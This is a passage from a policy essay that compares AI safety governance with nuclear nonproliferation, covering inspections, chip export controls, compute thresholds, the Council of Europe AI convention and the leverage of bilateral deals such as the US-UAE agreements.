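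The nuclear sentence is no more binding than the rest of the deal, but the word "continue" is important because both countries already had nuclear regulators, IAEA standards and a binding 123 agreement with each other. The governments could refer to "the highest standards" of nuclear safety because those standards existed. For AI models, they would first have had to decide which standards they meant. They could still have promised to develop some. The AI section does mention standards for AI models, but it doesn't connect them to safety.

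An inspector can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment and compare the results with the owner's records. Swabs from a building can reveal traces of uranium even after the owner removes it. The danger also depends partly on physical quantities such as enrichment, which is usually below 5 percent in reactor fuel and about 90 percent in weapons-grade uranium.

Physical inspections and rights of return do not work well for AI models. A developer can copy a model's weights to another country in minutes and leave the original where the inspector expects to find it. A right to demand the model's return would achieve little, because the other side could keep a copy. Inspectors also cannot measure a model's danger physically. They have to test what the model does, and a later user may remove its safeguards or connect it to new tools.

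Chips are more like uranium, because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Scholefield and colleagues cite research describing computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that governments can find it, deny it to someone and count it. Governments could require consent before a buyer resells chips, inspect the data centres that house them and, at least in principle, demand them back. American chip rules already do some of this.

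The resemblance to nuclear controls is limited. The same chips can train a harmless translation model or a dangerous biology model, so an inspector would learn little about the risk by counting them. A limit on the computing power used for training would be more informative, but experts disagree about where to set it. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms also let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power, so any limit would need regular revision. Limits on uranium enrichment do not have this problem, because better algorithms cannot make 3 percent enriched uranium usable in a bomb.

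Nuclear inspection is also less reliable than the comparison may suggest. Iraq hid weapons work from ordinary inspections before 1991, which is why the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol. Centrifuges for enriching uranium can be hidden in small or underground buildings. Similarly, AI inspectors at G42's campus in Abu Dhabi would see only the chips at that site, while a customer might train a dangerous model elsewhere. A safety agreement that covered only the partnership's own data centres would have much the same gap as the "covered sites" in the Saudi deal.

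### The case for putting safety terms elsewhere

Some people think bilateral technology agreements should leave AI safety to other instruments. Domestic law is the obvious alternative because a parliament can impose duties on developers directly, with fines and compensation. The European Union acted on its own when it required tests of the most capable models and let injured people sue. A commitment between two governments would still need national legislation before it could bind most companies.

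This argument depends on countries passing and enforcing such laws, but Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU, among their twenty jurisdictions, had a binding duty to evaluate models. The World Internet Conference report found that fewer than 30 percent of 24 countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. A country's laws can also do little about a model that someone runs abroad and uses to attack the country's hospitals.

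Technical networks are another option. The international network of testing institutes can change its methods in months, while diplomats may take years to amend an agreement. A test specified in a 2024 bilateral agreement might have been the wrong one by 2026. But the network cannot make a developer submit a model or respond to a bad result.

Multilateral treaties could apply the same rules to more countries. Scholefield and colleagues report three reasons researchers prefer international agreements to domestic regulation alone: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, harm crosses borders, and competing countries may neglect safety. All three are also reasons to include more than two countries in an agreement. If the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on strict tests, a developer could move to a third country without them.

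The best existing example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, is separate from the EU. The US, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU have all signed the convention. Signing shows an intention to join, but a country takes on the convention's full duties only if it ratifies the convention and the convention is in force.

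A country bound by the convention must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have procedures for identifying and reducing risks, and must consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or moratorium. It must also have an oversight body and provide effective remedies for human rights violations caused by AI. If a city used a faulty model to stop a family's housing benefit, for example, the family should have a way to challenge the decision. None of the bilateral AI partnerships contains a comparable duty.

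The convention's requirements for private developers are much weaker. Countries must address the risks from private companies, but each can either apply the convention's duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It generally excludes research on systems that are not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. It does not require anyone to test systems for dangerous abilities or to notify other countries after an incident.

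Enforcement of the convention is also weak. Governments report to a conference of the countries that have joined, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A developer could train a model capable of designing a pathogen in a country that has fully complied with the convention, so the convention does not replace safety evaluations of the most capable models. It is still good evidence that many governments can agree on legal duties and remedies.

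### The case for using bilateral deals

The main argument for bilateral safety terms is that governments accept conditions when they want something in return. The UAE wanted nuclear power, so it gave up enrichment and accepted wider inspections before it could receive exports under its nuclear agreement with the United States. More recently, G42 removed its Chinese hardware to obtain American chips. A general declaration on responsible AI would be unlikely to produce either result.

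The history of nuclear cooperation also suggests that bilateral oversight can begin before a multilateral system exists. The US concluded its first nuclear cooperation agreements with Canada and Taiwan in 1955, according to Kerr and Nikitin's table of agreements. The IAEA was founded in 1957, and the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. The US initially inspected some exports itself, then handed much of that work to the IAEA. Congress considerably tightened the conditions for cooperation in 1978. Two governments could start checking AI safety in the same way and let an international body take over once one exists.

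But a supplier's leverage to insist on safety depends on how much each side wants the deal, and it is weak when the supplier badly wants the sale or fears losing it to a rival. Saudi Arabia refused the conditions for years, and Washington eventually dropped them. The kingdom also had other possible suppliers, having sought bids for its first reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies.

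Suppliers can reduce this problem by agreeing on conditions among themselves. In 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members sell nuclear technology, made the Additional Protocol or a suitable regional arrangement a condition for selling enrichment technology. Its guidelines are not binding, and the Saudi deal departs from them, according to the Arms Control Association. Still, the association notes that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology. The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment could adopt a similar rule for AI, but they would have to either bring in China eventually or accept that it might offer easier terms.

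Leverage is also mostly one-sided. The US can impose conditions on a data centre in Abu Dhabi because it controls the chips. Britain has little such power over developers in California, and the US is unlikely to accept mandatory tests of its own companies in exchange for British cooperation on quantum computing. Bilateral safety terms are therefore most promising where one government supplies something scarce. They are less promising in broad partnerships like the US-UK deal, where better domestic laws would probably achieve more.

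The two approaches can also work together. Article 8 of the 2009 US-UAE agreement makes IAEA recommendations the minimum standard for physical protection at nuclear sites, including later versions if both countries accept them. Specialists can therefore update the technical details, while the bilateral agreement makes them binding. An AI agreement could make access to chips depend on completing safety evaluations that meet a standard maintained by the testing institutes. The institutes would first have to agree on that standard, and their joint exercises suggest this will take considerable work.
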